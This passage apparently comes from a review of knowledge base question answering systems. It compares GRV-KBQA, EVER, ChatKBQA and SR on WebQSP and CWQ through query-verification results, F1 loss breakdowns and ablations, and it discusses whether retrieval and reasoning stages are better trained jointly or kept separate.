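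*GRV-KBQA* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a query's structure with placeholders and then fill in the names. Before running the query, a program checks that each candidate entity has the required relations, in the right direction and at the right distance. Producing the structure and names together lowered accuracy on WebQSP from 75.1% to 70.5%, while skipping the check lowered it to 73.7%. The same language model learns both writing tasks with a summed loss, so stages can be trained together and still run separately.

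Here too, the queries improved more than the answers. On CWQ, GRV-KBQA's queries matched the gold query for 60.0% of the questions, compared with 46.6% for ChatKBQA, but its accuracy was only 1.6 points higher. The check also misses some wrong entities. For "Who will play Mr. Gray in the film?", the system wrote a query with the right structure and relations but chose another character instead of Christian Grey. That character had the same relations, so the query passed the check and returned the wrong actor.

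EVER, the system in *Execution as Verification*, runs the query in pieces. At each step, it describes in words what the step should find, writes a partial query, runs it, and checks whether the entities and results fit the description. If the step should find a film director but the name has been matched to a physicist, EVER tries another candidate. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report figures for CWQ that cast doubt on their own claim that the main problem in earlier systems is structural mistakes that stop queries from executing.

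| System | Lost because the query didn't execute | Lost on queries that did | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatKBQA | 8.3 | 13.9 | 77.8% |
| EVER | 5.5 | 13.3 | 81.2% |

The losses are in F1 points, calculated from the published rates of execution and of correctness among executed queries. ChatKBQA lost more F1 to queries that executed but gave wrong or incomplete answers than to queries that failed to execute. EVER mostly reduced the loss from queries that failed to execute. It may have corrected more wrong meanings than the 0.6-point difference suggests, because some of the newly executed queries were probably still wrong. The paper may also count queries that return empty results as non-executable, along with those that have broken syntax, since it argues that incorrect queries usually fail to match any path in the graph.

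The breakdown of gains by query length is better evidence for the structural diagnosis. If long queries fail because they are hard to write in one go, working in steps should help them most. EVER's lead over ChatKBQA on CWQ grows from 1.6 points on queries with up to two relations to 9.4 points on those with six or more, though only 2% of the questions need queries that long.

EVER's correction step seems to improve the final answers less than its logged repairs would suggest. On CWQ, 20.2% of partial queries triggered a retry, and 58.8% of those retries succeeded, so EVER rescued about 12% of all partial queries. Yet removing the correction step lowered F1 by only 1.9 points, compared with 2.8 for removing stepwise planning and 4.1 for removing the search that matches entity names. Many of the rescued queries evidently didn't need this check or didn't affect the final answer.

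### When the reasoner can't ask for more

Separate stages are easier to reuse, as SR's two reasoners show, and easier to test, because a researcher can replace one and keep the other. In experiments with a proper control, joint training changed SR's scores by between −0.9 and +2.5 points and CompKBQA's by about one point. These gains are small compared with the benefit of a clearer diagnosis, though they come from older and fairly small models.

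Passing results only one way, from retrieval to reasoning, may do more harm than training the two stages separately. If SR drops Spielberg's birthplace, NSM has no way to retrieve it. *Knowledge-enhanced Iterative Instruction Generation and Reasoning for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2022) describes a related problem in which systems that set their instructions before searching the graph can't recover after choosing a wrong intermediate entity. Its system therefore updates the instructions as it reasons.

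SR's coverage roughly limits how much a reasoner could gain by requesting more facts. Such a reasoner might recover some of the questions for which SR found no answer, which make up 20.5% of CWQ and 9.5% of WebQSP. The requests wouldn't directly help with the larger group of questions for which SR had already retrieved the answer. Even EVER, which can retry, only replaces candidates within the current step and leaves earlier steps unchanged.

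A system that lets the reasoner request more facts can still be diagnosed if it logs each request, what the search returned and what the reasoner did next. The log makes it possible to tell a wrong request from a correct one that the search failed to carry out. Although the stages work together on a question, they can still be tested separately by replaying the same requests with another retriever or giving the same results to another reasoner.
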